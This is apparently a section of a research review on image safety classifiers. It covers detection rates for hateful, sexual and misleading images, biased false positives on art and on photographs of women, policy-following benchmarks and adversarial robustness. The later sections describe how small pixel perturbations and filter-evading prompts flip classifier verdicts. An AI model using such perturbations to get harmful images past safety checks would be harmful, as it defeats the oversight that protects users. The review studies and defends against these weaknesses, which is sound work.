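Results on newer generated images also vary widely between detectors. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* compared three detectors with the labels two people gave to 400 generated pictures. OpenAI's Moderation API matched the human labels on 89.2% of the pictures, MultiHeaded on 73.5% and the Stable Diffusion checker on 59.0%. The checker's low score is probably due to its narrow coverage as well as the pictures' unfamiliar styles.

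Detectors can also miss unsafe images because the subject, rather than the style, is unfamiliar. In *AnimalFarm*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) studied racist and religiously hateful scenes in which animals or toys take the place of people, an old propaganda device that has returned in AI-generated videos. They collected 4,370 such images, all labelled hateful by people, and ran five detectors on them. GPT-5.5 caught 73.9%, Gemini 3.1 Flash 67.7%, Q16 57.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5 42.5% and LlavaGuard 28.0%. For 10.4% of the images, all five detectors failed.

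In one pair of pictures showing the same anti-Asian caricature, Q16 scored the version with a person 0.734 and the version with a cat 0.342. When the researchers mapped which regions influenced the score, the face mattered less in the cat picture, although the caricatured features were still there. They chose pairs in which the detector had failed on the animal version, so this example can't show how common such failures are.

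Two remedies give better evidence of why detectors miss these images. Chu and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Flash describe each picture, replace the animals in the description with people, and judge the result, each as a separate step. On their test images, this caught 92.7% of the hateful pictures and wrongly flagged only 3 of 3,650 harmless ones. Without the replacement step, it caught 69.2% of the hateful pictures. They also trained a small vision-language model on 1,338 images. It caught 97.2% of the hateful pictures, including 96.6% of those showing Labubu, a toy they had left out of the training set. The harmful meaning could therefore be detected from the pictures, but the original detectors had not learned to find it. However, the harmless pictures mostly showed everyday scenes, and a friendly cartoon about a minority group would be a harder test.

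### Memes and misleading documents

In a hateful meme, the words and the picture can each be harmless. The caption "Back where they belong" is cheerful over a photograph of wolves released into a forest but hateful over one of deported migrants. Detectors that look for hateful words, violence or hate symbols find none in the hateful version. To catch it, a detector has to read the caption, recognise what the photograph shows and know enough about the world to understand the two together. Facebook's widely used Hateful Memes dataset includes harmless memes that differ from hateful ones only in the picture or only in the words, so a detector needs both to classify them correctly.

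Training on memes helps, but the benefit may not extend to new topics. Bao and colleagues tested two versions of Pro-Cap, a detector made for memes. The version trained on COVID-19 memes caught 84.9% of the harmful memes in that set but only 5.0% of the hateful memes in Facebook's set. The version trained on Facebook's memes caught 30.1% of the hateful memes in that set and 8.7% of the harmful COVID-19 memes. Bao and colleagues' own system, which had no training on memes, classified 63% to 70% of the Facebook memes correctly, depending on which vision-language model it used. About 37% of the Facebook memes were hateful, so labeling every meme harmless would have been correct about 63% of the time.

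The F1 scores near 0.88 in *SingGuard* are much higher, but they may overstate how well detectors recognize hate. ShieldGemma 2 scored 0.82 on the same test, its best result of the six, although Google trained it only on sexual, dangerous and violent content. A detector with no training on hate should not do best on hateful memes if the test measures an understanding of hate. Its score could instead come from a high share of hateful memes in the test, or from flagging any provocative caption.

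*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined the explanations that VLMs gave for their verdicts on memes and found that the reasoning was sometimes flawed even when the verdict was correct. The VLMs also made errors because they reacted to individual keywords or missed coded language, irony or context.

Whether an image is harmful sometimes depends on the viewer's culture. In the *Going PLACES* project, participants in Nigeria reported a generated picture of a cat's eye as harmful because cats are locally associated with witchcraft. A detector could learn this association from enough local examples, but the picture would still be harmless to most people elsewhere.

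Detectors also miss many harmful images that consist largely of text. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 500 images whose harm lies in what people can do with them, such as forged records, fake login screens, or a cheerful cartoon poster with dangerous advice about medicines. It also included 200 harmless images of the same types. LlavaGuard caught 1.6% of the harmful images, and Shieldstral, the best of the specialised detectors, caught 44.0%. ShieldGemma 2 flagged 5.6% of the harmful images and 5.5% of the harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them.

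GPT-5.4, with a general safety policy, caught 62.6% of the unsafe images. Recall rose to 90.8% when the researchers instead had it check separately whether an image contained relevant content, whether that content was seriously harmful, and whether the image's design supported the harm. Neither method flagged any of the 200 harmless images. So the model could detect most of the harmful images when told what to check. The poster, for example, is dangerous because of its text, which a VLM can read.

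Llama Guard 4, Meta's newer safety model, caught 14.6% of the images when given only the image and 43.0% when also given the prompt. The prompt can reveal a purpose that the image doesn't show. A fake bank statement may look exactly like a real one, but a prompt that asks for one to support a false loan application makes its purpose much clearer.

### Facts that are not in the picture

For some rules, better training cannot remove the errors. A detector's score depends only on the image, so two identical images must get the same score. If only one of them breaks the policy, the detector will be wrong about one of the two.

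Lack of consent is the clearest example of what detectors miss. Two people could upload the same nude photograph, one with the subject's permission and one without, and the pixels would be identical. If someone asks a generator to undress a friend in a holiday photograph, a detector can find the nudity in the result but cannot determine whether the friend agreed. A policy that allows adult content but forbids non-consensual images therefore depends on information from outside the image, such as a record of permission or a complaint from the person shown.

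**Age** is more visible in an image. A model can estimate how old someone looks, which is usually enough to recognize a small child. Apparent age is not enough near the legal boundary, because some 20-year-olds look younger than some 17-year-olds. A higher threshold for apparent age would miss fewer minors but block more adults. A person invented by a generator has no actual age, so a policy on such images has to be based on appearance.

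Detectors identify famous people more easily than private ones. The Qwen model that Zhang and colleagues tested caught 96.7% of risky pictures of political figures when given only a definition of the category, presumably because it had seen many photographs of them in training. To recognise a private person, a system needs a reference photograph, and even a good match shows only that the two faces look alike.

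**Whether a scene is real** can mean whether a camera or a generator made the picture, which specialised detectors check, or whether the claim attached to it is true. A genuine photograph of a flood ten years ago becomes misinformation when somebody posts it as today's news. Zhu and colleagues point out that a synthetic image is not necessarily harmful. An openly labelled AI illustration of a flood, for example, is unlikely to deceive anyone.

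Operators can get around some of these limits by writing rules about visible things, which a detector can check. A service might forbid all sexual edits of uploaded photographs of people, which makes consent irrelevant, or forbid sexual images of anyone who looks under 25. Such rules also block some pictures that the people in them had agreed to.

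## What do detectors flag wrongly, and can they follow different rules?

A rule against visible nudity is easy for a detector to check, but it also covers some paintings, health leaflets and family photographs. Whether flagging them is a mistake depends on the policy. Detectors also flag many pictures that almost any policy would allow, and do so more often for some groups of people than for others.

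### Nude art

In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) ran three free detectors on three sets of pictures to measure how often detectors mistake art for pornography. Social media companies keep their own detectors secret, so the researchers used NudeNet, OpenNSFW2 (a model that Yahoo uses) and Private Detector (from the dating company Bumble) as stand-ins.

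The campaign group Don't Delete Art supplied 143 contemporary nude artworks that platforms, most often Instagram, had removed between 2016 and 2023. Another 3,173 works, tagged "male-nude" or "female-nude", came from the online collection WikiArt. For comparison, the researchers collected 3,043 recent pornographic pictures from Reddit. The table gives the percentage that each detector flagged.

| Detector | Censored contemporary art | WikiArt nudes | Pornography |
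|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7 | 8.0 | 95.8 |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9 | 35.8 | 94.7 |
| Private Detector | 21.5 | 7.4 | 72.2 |

The researchers counted all art as safe, so the art columns show false positive rates. Private Detector flagged the least art, but it also missed more than a quarter of the pornography, so its low false positive rate mainly reflects leniency. Comparing NudeNet with OpenNSFW2 is fairer because they caught almost the same share of pornography, yet OpenNSFW2 flagged more than four times as many WikiArt nudes.

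The rates for the censored works probably overstate the problem for contemporary art in general, because the set contains only pictures that platforms had already removed. The three detectors still disagreed on 83 of the 143 works. All three flagged 5 and all three passed 55. The 5 works were no more explicit than the 55, but they tended to show the body in the centre of the picture with fewer other elements around it.

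Flagging also varied with the artist's style. All three detectors flagged 11 of the 53 WikiArt pictures by the painter Zinaida Serebriakova, compared with 3 of 54 by Amedeo Modigliani. NudeNet flagged 8.3% of female nudes and 5.5% of male ones, and Private Detector flagged 7.7% and 4.5%. OpenNSFW2 showed almost no difference overall.

Riccio and colleagues tried to correct the detectors by training them further on other pictures from WikiArt and Reddit. All three then correctly classified more than 95% of the held-out pictures from those two sources, but they passed only about 60% of the censored art. Private Detector's pass rate on the censored art fell from 78.5% to 57.9%. The researchers concluded that a picture alone may not contain enough information to separate art from pornography.

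A simpler explanation is that the detectors had learned to tell paintings from photographs. WikiArt is mostly paintings, the Reddit pictures were mostly photographs, and 67% of the censored works were photographs or photorealistic drawings.

The researchers' last experiment fits this explanation better than their own. They compared each picture's CLIP embedding with the embeddings of ten phrases, five describing art (such as "Fine Art Nudity") and five describing pornography (such as "Obscene Nudity"). They then classified the picture by a weighted vote in which closer phrases counted for more. This method wrongly flagged 15.3% of the censored works and 2.1% of the WikiArt nudes, and it caught 82.8% of the pornography, beating Private Detector on all three sets. Riccio and colleagues credit the combination of images and text. But they used the same ten phrases for every picture and gave CLIP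 no titles or captions, so the method must have separated art from pornography by what was visible in the pictures.

The method still missed about four times as much pornography as NudeNet did. None of the pictures it missed showed intercourse, and most showed women in refined poses and careful lighting. Its results may have depended partly on how polished a picture looked.

### Uneven errors in everyday photographs

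In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) used ordinary photographs to test LAION's CLIP-based detector, the Stable Diffusion safety checker and NSFW-CNN, a convolutional network. The photographs came from two research collections, Google's Conceptual Captions, which was gathered from the web by software, and Microsoft's COCO, which mostly shows everyday scenes. Annotators had already recorded the apparent gender and skin tone of the people in them. Leu and colleagues treated every photograph as safe and counted each flag as a false positive.

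The table gives false positive rates in percent for Conceptual Captions.

| Detector | Women | Men | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's detector | 18.5 | 0.7 | 8.4 | 1.9 |
| Stable Diffusion checker | 5.5 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

LAION's detector flagged pictures of women 28 times as often as pictures of men. Most of the flagged women were doing something ordinary, such as playing sport, eating or posing for the camera. Few men were flagged, and many of them had features that people associate with femininity. The detector wrongly flagged only one of 11,685 pictures without people.

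Some of the gap may come from the photographs. Conceptual Captions has loose rules for including images, and if its pictures of women are more often suggestive than its pictures of men, some of these flags are not clear mistakes. On COCO, where this should be less of a problem, LAION's detector still flagged 5.1% of pictures of women and 0.8% of pictures of men, a sixfold difference. The Stable Diffusion checker flagged 1.2% of each.

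The researchers tested what triggered the CLIP-based detectors by covering random parts of a picture and measuring how the score changed. The scores of LAION's detector depended mainly on faces, especially women's. In one picture, a woman's face affected the score most, even though the man beside her was showing much more skin. Pornography collections contain many pictures of women, so a detector can lower its training error by treating a female face as evidence of pornography. The Stable Diffusion checker also reacted to sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts, which makes sense for a detector that compares pictures with sexual words.

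The results for skin tone are less certain. Lighter-skinned people had higher false positive rates with every detector in both collections, but the collections contain about eight times as many pictures of them. NSFW-CNN's rate for darker-skinned people in Conceptual Captions corresponds to a single picture. The researchers analysed gender and skin tone separately, so different proportions of women and men in the two groups could explain part of the gap.

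A low false positive rate is not necessarily good for a group, either. If a detector gives lower scores to all pictures of darker-skinned people, it will also miss more of the pictures that abuse them. Leu and colleagues did not measure misses, partly because collecting unsafe pictures raises ethical problems.

The detectors flagged pictures of young people more often than pictures of older adults. LAION's detector flagged 12.3% of the pictures of people aged about 15 to 29 and 3.5% of those aged 30 to 64. The Stable Diffusion checker flagged 9.1% of the pictures of children, its highest rate for any age group. (The paper's text attributes the highest rate for children to LAION's detector, but its table does not.) The checker becomes stricter when a picture resembles its concepts for children, which may contribute to its high rate. Many of the flagged pictures showed babies undressed or in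 nappies. A parent would consider these flags errors, but a platform might reasonably want a person to review such pictures before publishing them.

When developers use a detector to clean training data, these errors change who appears in it. The Conceptual Captions pictures in the audit include 1.75 pictures of men for every picture of women. Removing everything that LAION's detector flagged would raise that ratio to about 2.1. A generator trained on the filtered data would learn from fewer pictures of women, and only from those the detector rated least likely to be unsafe.

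Neither study compared cultures or sexual orientations. *Queering the Audits* (2026) addresses sexual orientation but does not measure error rates. In it, four workshop participants examined a hypothetical detector that removes "sexually explicit" pictures from social media. They worried that such systems treat queer bodies and expression as sexual by default. They considered the definition of "sexually explicit" the most important design choice, because a detector that applied a biased definition perfectly would still remove the wrong pictures. They also expected people to censor themselves when they could not learn what had triggered a removal.

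### When an error is a disagreement

A detector's correct verdict can become a mistake when the definition of unsafe changes, as happened when Google relabelled part of UnsafeBench. The original annotators called 42% of the pictures in the full violence category unsafe, but far fewer of the relabelled pictures counted as violations under the narrower policy in *ShieldGemma 2*.

Suppose that 42 of 100 pictures are unsafe under the original labels, and 5 of those remain unsafe under Google's policy (the 5 is invented). A detector that reproduces the original labels perfectly flags all 42. Under Google's policy, 37 of those flags are false, which gives the detector a false positive rate of 39% and a precision of 12%. A detector that follows Google's policy perfectly flags only 5 of the 42 pictures that the original labels mark unsafe, so its recall under those labels is 12%.

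LlavaGuard's results on the relabelled pictures partly separate disagreement about policy from error. It flagged 87% of the pictures that Google considered free of forbidden violence when the prompt contained LlavaGuard's own, broader policy, and 60% when the prompt contained Google's. The 27-point drop shows how much the written policy mattered. Most of the flags that remained are mistakes by the standard of an operator using Google's policy, because the relevant rule was in the prompt.

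Some benchmark labels are wrong or disputed. While testing their own system, Bao and colleagues found inconsistent or controversial labels in five widely used datasets. They had people relabel the images and sent corrections to the maintainers, two of whom had accepted them by publication.

### Policies supplied at run time

Some detectors can follow a different policy for each service, which helps when operators disagree about what is unsafe. PerspectiveVision, the detector that Qu and colleagues built, lets users choose which of eleven categories count as unsafe. Users can therefore permit all political pictures, but they cannot permit nudity in paintings while forbidding it in photographs. Other detectors accept detailed written rules. *SafeVision* (2025) describes a detector that aims to reduce the need for retraining when a policy changes, and that can return a label with or without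 an explanation.

Piao and colleagues built SafeEditBench to test whether such detectors follow the policy they receive. They took unsafe pictures from LlavaGuard's test set and used an image editor to change only the offending detail, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People labelled about 60 pairs of original and edited pictures under five policies. The share of pictures labelled unsafe ranged from none under the most permissive policy, which allows everything, to 59% under the strictest, which forbids even a kiss.

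Under the policy that allows everything, ShieldGemma 2 still flagged 55% of the pictures, and the general-purpose model GLM-4V-9B flagged all of them. Under the strictest policy, GLM-4V-9B had the highest F1 of any model in the main comparison, 73.4%. This score isn't evidence of skill, because flagging every picture would score 74.2%.

Training on a single policy made the model worse at following others. A Qwen model fine-tuned on the most permissive policy with fixed example answers learned to label everything "safe" and scored zero under the other four policies. All its training answers had been "safe", so it could get them right without using the policy. Fine-tuning on the strictest policy raised F1 under that policy from 70.3% to 84.4%, but lowered accuracy under the most permissive one from 47.5% to 40.7%.

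The team's own detector, SafeGuard-VL, learns to describe unsafe pictures before it learns to apply a policy to them. General VLMs tend to leave unsafe details out of their descriptions, so the researchers had Qwen2.5-VL describe about 100,000 unsafe pictures and used a more permissive model to restore the missing details with as few changes as possible. They trained Qwen2.5-VL on the corrected descriptions, then used reinforcement learning to reward verdicts that matched the policy in the prompt.

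Training on the corrected descriptions gave the model an F1 of 67.0% on UnsafeBench, compared with 53.2% without the corrections, and reinforcement learning raised it to 72.2%. But UnsafeBench has only one set of labels. On SafeEditBench, a version trained only with reinforcement learning scored 45.6% overall, below the 48.7% of the untrained Qwen2.5-VL. Adding edited pairs to its training data raised its score to 49.4%. Training had therefore improved the model's recognition of unsafe content but did little to help it change its verdict when the policy changed.

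### One picture under several policies

Song and colleagues designed PolicyShiftBench to measure directly whether detectors can follow different rules. Its 2,000 test cases use 265 pictures, each paired with seven or eight different prompts. Every prompt combines policies for seven categories: nudity, violence, regulated goods, brands, cultural sensitivities, privacy and text. A picture is unsafe if any of the seven policies forbids it.

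Each policy exists both as text for the detector to read and as a small program that determines the correct answer. For the general social media policy, the part of the program that deals with exposed bodies is:

block if (exposed genitals or female nipples) and not (artistic context or cultural or sporting nudity)

The family policy drops the exceptions:

block if (exposed genitals or female nipples)

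For an oil painting of a nude woman in an ordinary pose, "exposed" and "artistic context" are both true, so the social media policy allows the painting and the family policy blocks it. The table also covers the benchmark's other three nudity policies and a second picture, a photograph from a health leaflet about checking breasts for lumps.

| Policy | Nude oil painting | Health photograph |
|---|---|---|
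| General social media | Pass | Block |
| Family | Block | Block |
| Lingerie shop | Block | Block |
| Medical reference | Block | Pass |
| Creative community | Pass | Pass |

No fixed detector can follow all five policies, however well it recognises nudity. The written rules can also be unclear. The social media policy's text allows medical content, but its program makes no medical exception, so a model could reasonably allow the health photograph and be marked wrong. People who checked a sample of the benchmark's labels judged 95% of them reasonable.

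F1 is a poor measure here because a detector can score well without reading the policy. If it calls the painting unsafe under both the social media and the family policy, it has a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 67%. Song and colleagues therefore introduced the Policy Shift Score (PSS). They group the test cases by picture and category, and within each group they form every pair of cases with different correct answers. A pair earns one point if the detector gets both cases right and nothing otherwise:

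group score = pairs with both verdicts right / all pairs with different correct answers

PSS = average of the group scores

Suppose a detector passes the painting under the social media policy, blocks it under the family policy and passes it under the lingerie shop's policy. The correct verdict under the social media policy differs from the correct verdict under each of the other two, which gives two pairs to score. The detector gets both verdicts right only in the pair with the family policy, so the group score is 50%. A detector that gives the same verdict under every policy scores zero.

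The table gives averages over policies like those used to train the team's own detector and policies held back from its training. The rows for flagging everything and tossing a coin are calculated from the benchmark's even split between safe and unsafe cases.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | PSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 50.0 | 66.7 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 50.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 52.2 | 59.2 | 3.2 |
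| SafeGuard-VL, reinforcement learning only | 53.4 | 51.0 | 4.0 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 50.8 | 36.1 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 76.9 | 72.1 |
| People | 89.0 | 90.1 | – |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B has a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but a PSS of only 3.2%. Random guessing would get a higher PSS, because it would sometimes give different answers to the two cases. The specialised detectors had an accuracy near 50% and a PSS near zero, so they must have given the same verdict under both policies almost every time. The large general models did better but were still far from perfect, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

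PolicyShiftGuard is the team's own detector, built on Qwen2.5-VL. Its training began with 3,000 examples in which the researchers shuffled and renamed the policies, so that the model could not rely on their position or label. They then trained it on 1,908 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair show the same picture, but one contains a policy that blocks it and the other a policy that allows it. An extra term in the training loss compares the model's "unsafe" scores for the two:

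pair loss = max(0, m − (score under blocking policy − score under allowing policy))

With a margin m of 1 and scores of 2.0 and 1.7 (invented numbers), the loss is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. It reaches zero only when the scores are at least 1 apart, so the model has to connect the nudity to the rule as well as recognise it. Removing this loss term while keeping the same training examples lowered average F1 from 76.9% to 59.2%.

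PolicyShiftGuard also did well on SafeEditBench, another team's benchmark, scoring 61.7% compared with 48.7% for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL. On several cultural rules held back from its training, such as forbidding tattoos on a Japanese hot-spring booking site or beef in a service for Hindu users, it was right 80.8% of the time. That was close to Gemini 3 Flash (83.1%) and far above ShieldGemma 2 (47.5%). But these rules reduce a culture to a few visible objects, and deciding what its members would find offensive is harder.

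PolicyShiftGuard learned to handle variations on familiar rules, but it did poorly on a privacy rule that reversed the ones it was trained on. All the privacy policies in its training forbid pictures of identity documents and bank cards. The privacy policy held back from training is for an identity-checking service, so it allows only those pictures and blocks everything else. PolicyShiftGuard got 15.3% of these cases right, while Gemini 3 Flash got 92.0%. PolicyShiftGuard still has a PSS of 70.4% on the held-back set, possibly because the set contains no other privacy policy to pair with this one.

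### How strict should a detector be?

The case for strictness is strongest where a miss does lasting harm. An intimate picture can spread before its subject knows it exists, and removing it later does not undo the harm. Children also come across unsafe pictures without looking for them. Bao and colleagues cite a British survey in which 55% of 14- to 17-year-olds had seen inappropriate sexual or violent content online, mostly by accident. In the tests on art, replacing Private Detector with NudeNet would cut the share of pornography that gets through from 28% to 4%, but raise the share of censored artworks flagged from 22% to 35%. A service for young children would probably accept that trade-off, since few of its users need to see contemporary nudes.

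On a general platform, the people harmed when harmless pictures are removed are often not the people the rule protects. Artists can lose sales and an audience, and patients can lose access to pictures that would help them recognise a disease. Lowering the threshold also adds false alarms among pictures that scored just below the old one, and with a detector like LAION's, those pictures probably show women far more often than men. A rule intended to protect women from abuse can therefore remove a disproportionate number of harmless pictures of them.

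This conflict is hard to avoid because a detector cannot tell whether the person in a nude picture consented, so only a ban on all nude pictures covers every non-consensual one. An exception for art or medicine helps artists and patients, but the detector then has to reliably recognise genuine artistic or medical contexts, which abusers can imitate.

An operator can be stricter about some images than others. Four of the five nudity policies in PolicyShiftBench forbid any sexualisation of minors without exception, including the lenient one for creative communities, which allows artistic nudity and sexual poses by adults. The fifth, a medical policy, makes an exception for medical and educational images. A platform could block suspected images of child abuse even at a low detector score, and send uncertain nudes of adults to a reviewer who can consider the caption, the artist's account or a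 complaint from the person shown. Artists could also appeal to that reviewer, an option that participants in *Queering the Audits* found missing from automated removal.

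## How stable is a decision when the image is altered?

A well-chosen threshold is of little use if a slight change to an image reverses the detector's decision. Researchers test for this by altering images that a detector has classified correctly and running the detector on the altered versions. The results depend heavily on whether the alterations are random or chosen to mislead the detector.

### Random and chosen changes

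Random noise raises or lowers each pixel value by chance. An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change that can be just as small, but it shifts every value in the direction that increases the detector's error.

A simplified detector shows how much this matters. Suppose it is a linear classifier that works directly on the pixel values. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Let every weight be either +0.001 or −0.001, and let each value, on a scale from 0 to 1, move by 0.01:

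chosen change: 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 1.5

random change: √150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.004 (typical size)

The random shifts mostly cancel out, while the chosen ones all move the score in the same direction, so their effect is almost 400 times as large. Real detectors are more complicated, but many behave similarly for changes this small.

A person sees the same picture in both cases. A shift of 0.01 is about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, which is too small a change to hide a body or a weapon.

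### The UnsafeBench test

Qu and colleagues tested seven of their eight detectors for stability. They left out GPT-4V because OpenAI does not provide access to the model's internals, which is needed to calculate changes that cause errors. For each of the others, they drew three random samples of 500 images that the detector had classified correctly. They altered the images with random noise and with three standard algorithms that search for changes that cause errors, and limited every change to 0.01.

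The table gives robust accuracy, the percentage of correct decisions that stayed correct after the image was altered. The first two columns of figures are for real pictures, and the second of these shows the result for whichever algorithm lowered accuracy the most.

| Detector | Random noise | Most damaging algorithm | Average of all four, real | Average of all four, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
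| NudeNet | 100 | 0 | 29.9 | 29.0 |
| Stable Diffusion checker | 100 | 0 | 41.3 | 35.5 |
| Q16 | 100 | 0.2 | 41.7 | 35.7 |
| MultiHeaded | 100 | 0.1 | 50.7 | 40.8 |
| LAION's detector | 99.9 | 0.1 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
| InstructBLIP | 99.5 | 16.3 | 56.3 | 63.4 |
| LLaVA | 94.5 | 45.8 | 72.5 | 66.6 |

The averages make the older detectors look more stable than they are, because random noise counts for a quarter of each average and had almost no effect on these detectors. A detector that failed on every deliberately chosen change would still score 25%. Without random noise, NudeNet's average on real pictures falls from 29.9% to 6.6%. An attacker would use whichever method worked best, so the "most damaging" column is a better guide to security. By that measure, all five older detectors got nearly every altered picture wrong.

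The good results for random noise apply only to very faint noise. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026), a July audit of three commercial moderation services, found that ordinary image changes altered some of each service's verdicts.

### Why some detectors did better

Six of the seven detectors had lower average robust accuracy on generated images than on real ones. Qu and colleagues argue that generated images lie closer to the decision boundary, so a smaller change can flip the verdict. They examined four of the older detectors and found that confidence tended to be lower for images whose verdicts flipped, and lower for generated images than for real ones.

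This only partly supports their explanation. LAION's detector was about equally confident on real and generated images, yet its robust accuracy was 6 points lower on generated ones. Qu and colleagues add that changes designed to raise the detectors' error raised it more on generated images, but this comes close to restating the result. InstructBLIP is an exception, with robust accuracy 7 points higher on generated images. The most damaging algorithm made the older detectors fail on almost all images of both kinds, so any extra distance from the decision boundary gave real images little protection.

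Their other explanation is that large pre-trained models make detectors more stable. NudeNet, which notAI-tech trained from scratch, had the lowest averages, the CLIP-based detectors came next, and the VLMs had the highest. However, NudeNet was the only one trained from scratch, and it also differs from the others in its architecture and test images. Pre-training does not explain the differences among the CLIP-based detectors either. Under one of the algorithms, LAION's detector kept 42.3% of its correct verdicts on real pictures and the Stable Diffusion checker kept 4.7%, although both use the same CLIP model.

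Part of the VLMs' lead may come from a weaker test. A second model has to interpret LLaVA's written answers, which makes it harder to calculate a change that flips the final verdict. The algorithm that brought the older detectors close to zero left LLaVA at 71.2% on real pictures, while another algorithm with the same limit of 0.01 left it at 45.8%. The first algorithm must therefore have failed to find many changes that would have worked, and a more thorough search might have lowered LLaVA's score further.

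In *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024) tested Meta's VLM for checking conversations about images. When they shifted pixel values by up to 8/255, about three times the UnsafeBench limit, the share of harmful requests that the model called safe rose from 21% to 70%. The share rose only from 6% to 22% when the model judged the assistant's written reply to such a request, because the model then relied mainly on the text. The test used only 100 conversations, but it gives little reason to think that VLMs are inherently stable. Chi and colleagues wrote that researchers at the time considered complete robustness impossible. They recommended checking both requests and replies, and training the model on altered images.

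### Training for stability

PerspectiveVision, the version of LLaVA that Qu and colleagues fine-tuned on UnsafeBench, did much better on their stability test. Its average robust accuracy was 95.2% on held-out UnsafeBench images and 91.2% on the generated images from MultiHeaded's training set, compared with averages of 66.6% to 72.5% for LLaVA without this fine-tuning. Under the most damaging algorithm, PerspectiveVision's robust accuracy was still 92.6% on the first set and 88.4% on the second.

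The size of the gain is surprising, because the researchers did not train PerspectiveVision on deliberately altered images. Fine-tuning may have made its classifications more decisive, or it may have made harmful changes harder for these particular algorithms to find without making them rarer. To tell these apart, a tester would have to study the new model and adapt the search to it, as a determined attacker would, but Qu and colleagues reused the same algorithms and limit.

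Robust accuracy also leaves out every image that the detector misjudged before anyone altered it. If those images stay misjudged, then for unsafe images:

recall after alteration = original recall × robust accuracy

A detector with a recall of 70% and a robust accuracy of 91% would catch about 64% of altered unsafe images. This matters for PerspectiveVision because its F1 on MultiHeaded's images was only 67.5% before any alteration.

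Adversarial training addresses the problem more directly. Developers search for harmful changes during training and teach the model to resist them. (The "adversarial" training data described in *ShieldGemma 2* are generated images designed to be hard to judge, which is a different idea.) Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, retrained CLIP's image encoder in this way. For each training picture, their method minimises

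loss = largest value, over all small changes, of ‖original embedding of the picture − new embedding of the altered picture‖²

The new encoder learns to give an altered picture almost the same embedding that the original CLIP gave the unaltered one. Training it requires no safety labels, and developers can replace the original with it in existing tools.

The researchers then built a simple pornography detector that compares each picture with 1,500 labelled reference images and copies the label of the closest one. The table shows the percentage of pictures it classified correctly. The altered pictures contain shifts of up to 8/255.

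| Encoder | Pornography, unaltered | Pornography, altered | Safe pictures, unaltered | Safe pictures, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 91.6 | 4.2 | 89.4 | 1.0 |
| Retrained CLIP | 92.2 | 75.0 | 88.6 | 50.6 |

Both encoders began as the same pre-trained model, so large-scale pre-training alone did not protect this detector. Retraining greatly improved its stability and had little effect on its accuracy on unaltered pictures. Chosen changes can also cause false alarms, as the columns for safe pictures show. Even the retrained encoder classified only about half of the altered safe pictures correctly.

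Croce and colleagues also checked whether their search for harmful changes was too weak. On a related task, judging which of two pictures looks more like a third, running the search ten times longer barely reduced the retrained model's accuracy. A different search method found no further failures.

The pornography test still assumed an attacker who knew the encoder but not the reference images. A detector can look safer than it is when the attacker lacks such knowledge. When Croce and colleagues tested LAION's detector, it caught 28.2% of the altered pornography if the attacker knew only its CLIP encoder, and none if the attacker knew the whole detector. They also did not test the retrained encoder on violent or hateful pictures, where a stable embedding might be less useful because the categories are harder to separate.

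### Espresso's two concepts

Das, Duddu and colleagues (2024), in *Espresso*, tried to make a CLIP-based detector more stable by changing what it compares. The Stable Diffusion checker measures only how close a picture is to unacceptable concepts, so a picture can pass by moving away from them in any direction. Espresso compares the picture with an unacceptable concept and an acceptable one, such as "violence" and "peaceful". With u as the picture's similarity to the first and a as its similarity to the second:

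score = e^(100u) / (e^(100u) + e^(100a))

Suppose a nude picture has a similarity of 0.21 to "nudity" and 0.19 to "clean", the acceptable concept that Das and colleagues chose (the similarities are invented). Its Espresso score is 0.88. If altering the picture lowers the similarities to 0.17 and 0.16, the score falls to 0.73, and Espresso still blocks the picture at a threshold of 0.5. A checker that blocks images only when their similarity to "nudity" is at least 0.19 would let the altered version through.

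The researchers also fine-tuned CLIP to separate the two concepts, using ten prompts for each and one image per prompt. They rejected "clothed" as the opposite of "nudity" because it led Espresso to block acceptable pictures that showed a little bare skin.

The table compares the percentage of images that Espresso and MultiHeaded each missed. The images came from the I2P prompts and from hostile prompts, which were generated with five methods for getting past filters. For hostile prompts, the table shows the result for the method that worked best against each detector.

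| Concept | MultiHeaded, I2P | Espresso, I2P | MultiHeaded, hostile | Espresso, hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 39 | 14 | 95 | 40 |
| Violence | 90 | 20 | 91 | 38 |
| Disturbing | 89 | 53 | 100 | 70 |
| Hateful | 100 | 42 | 100 | 37 |

Espresso missed fewer images in every row but still missed 70% of the disturbing ones in the worst case. It wrongly flagged 1% to 8% of pictures made from everyday captions, depending on the concept, compared with 1% for MultiHeaded.

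The miss rates for both detectors are probably overstated, because the test appears to count every image from an I2P prompt as unsafe, and many of these prompts produce harmless pictures. This may explain why MultiHeaded missed every image counted as hateful. For the same reason, some of the additional images Espresso flagged could be false alarms, which a test on everyday captions would not reveal.

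Das and colleagues considered attackers who adapt. They assumed that the attacker had full access to the filter, and they modified existing attacks to account for it. But these attackers could influence a picture only through the prompt, which is realistic for output screening, where the generator produces the pixels. The experiments did not cover attackers who upload a picture and can therefore change its pixels directly. All the images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the researchers left adversarial training of Espresso for later work.

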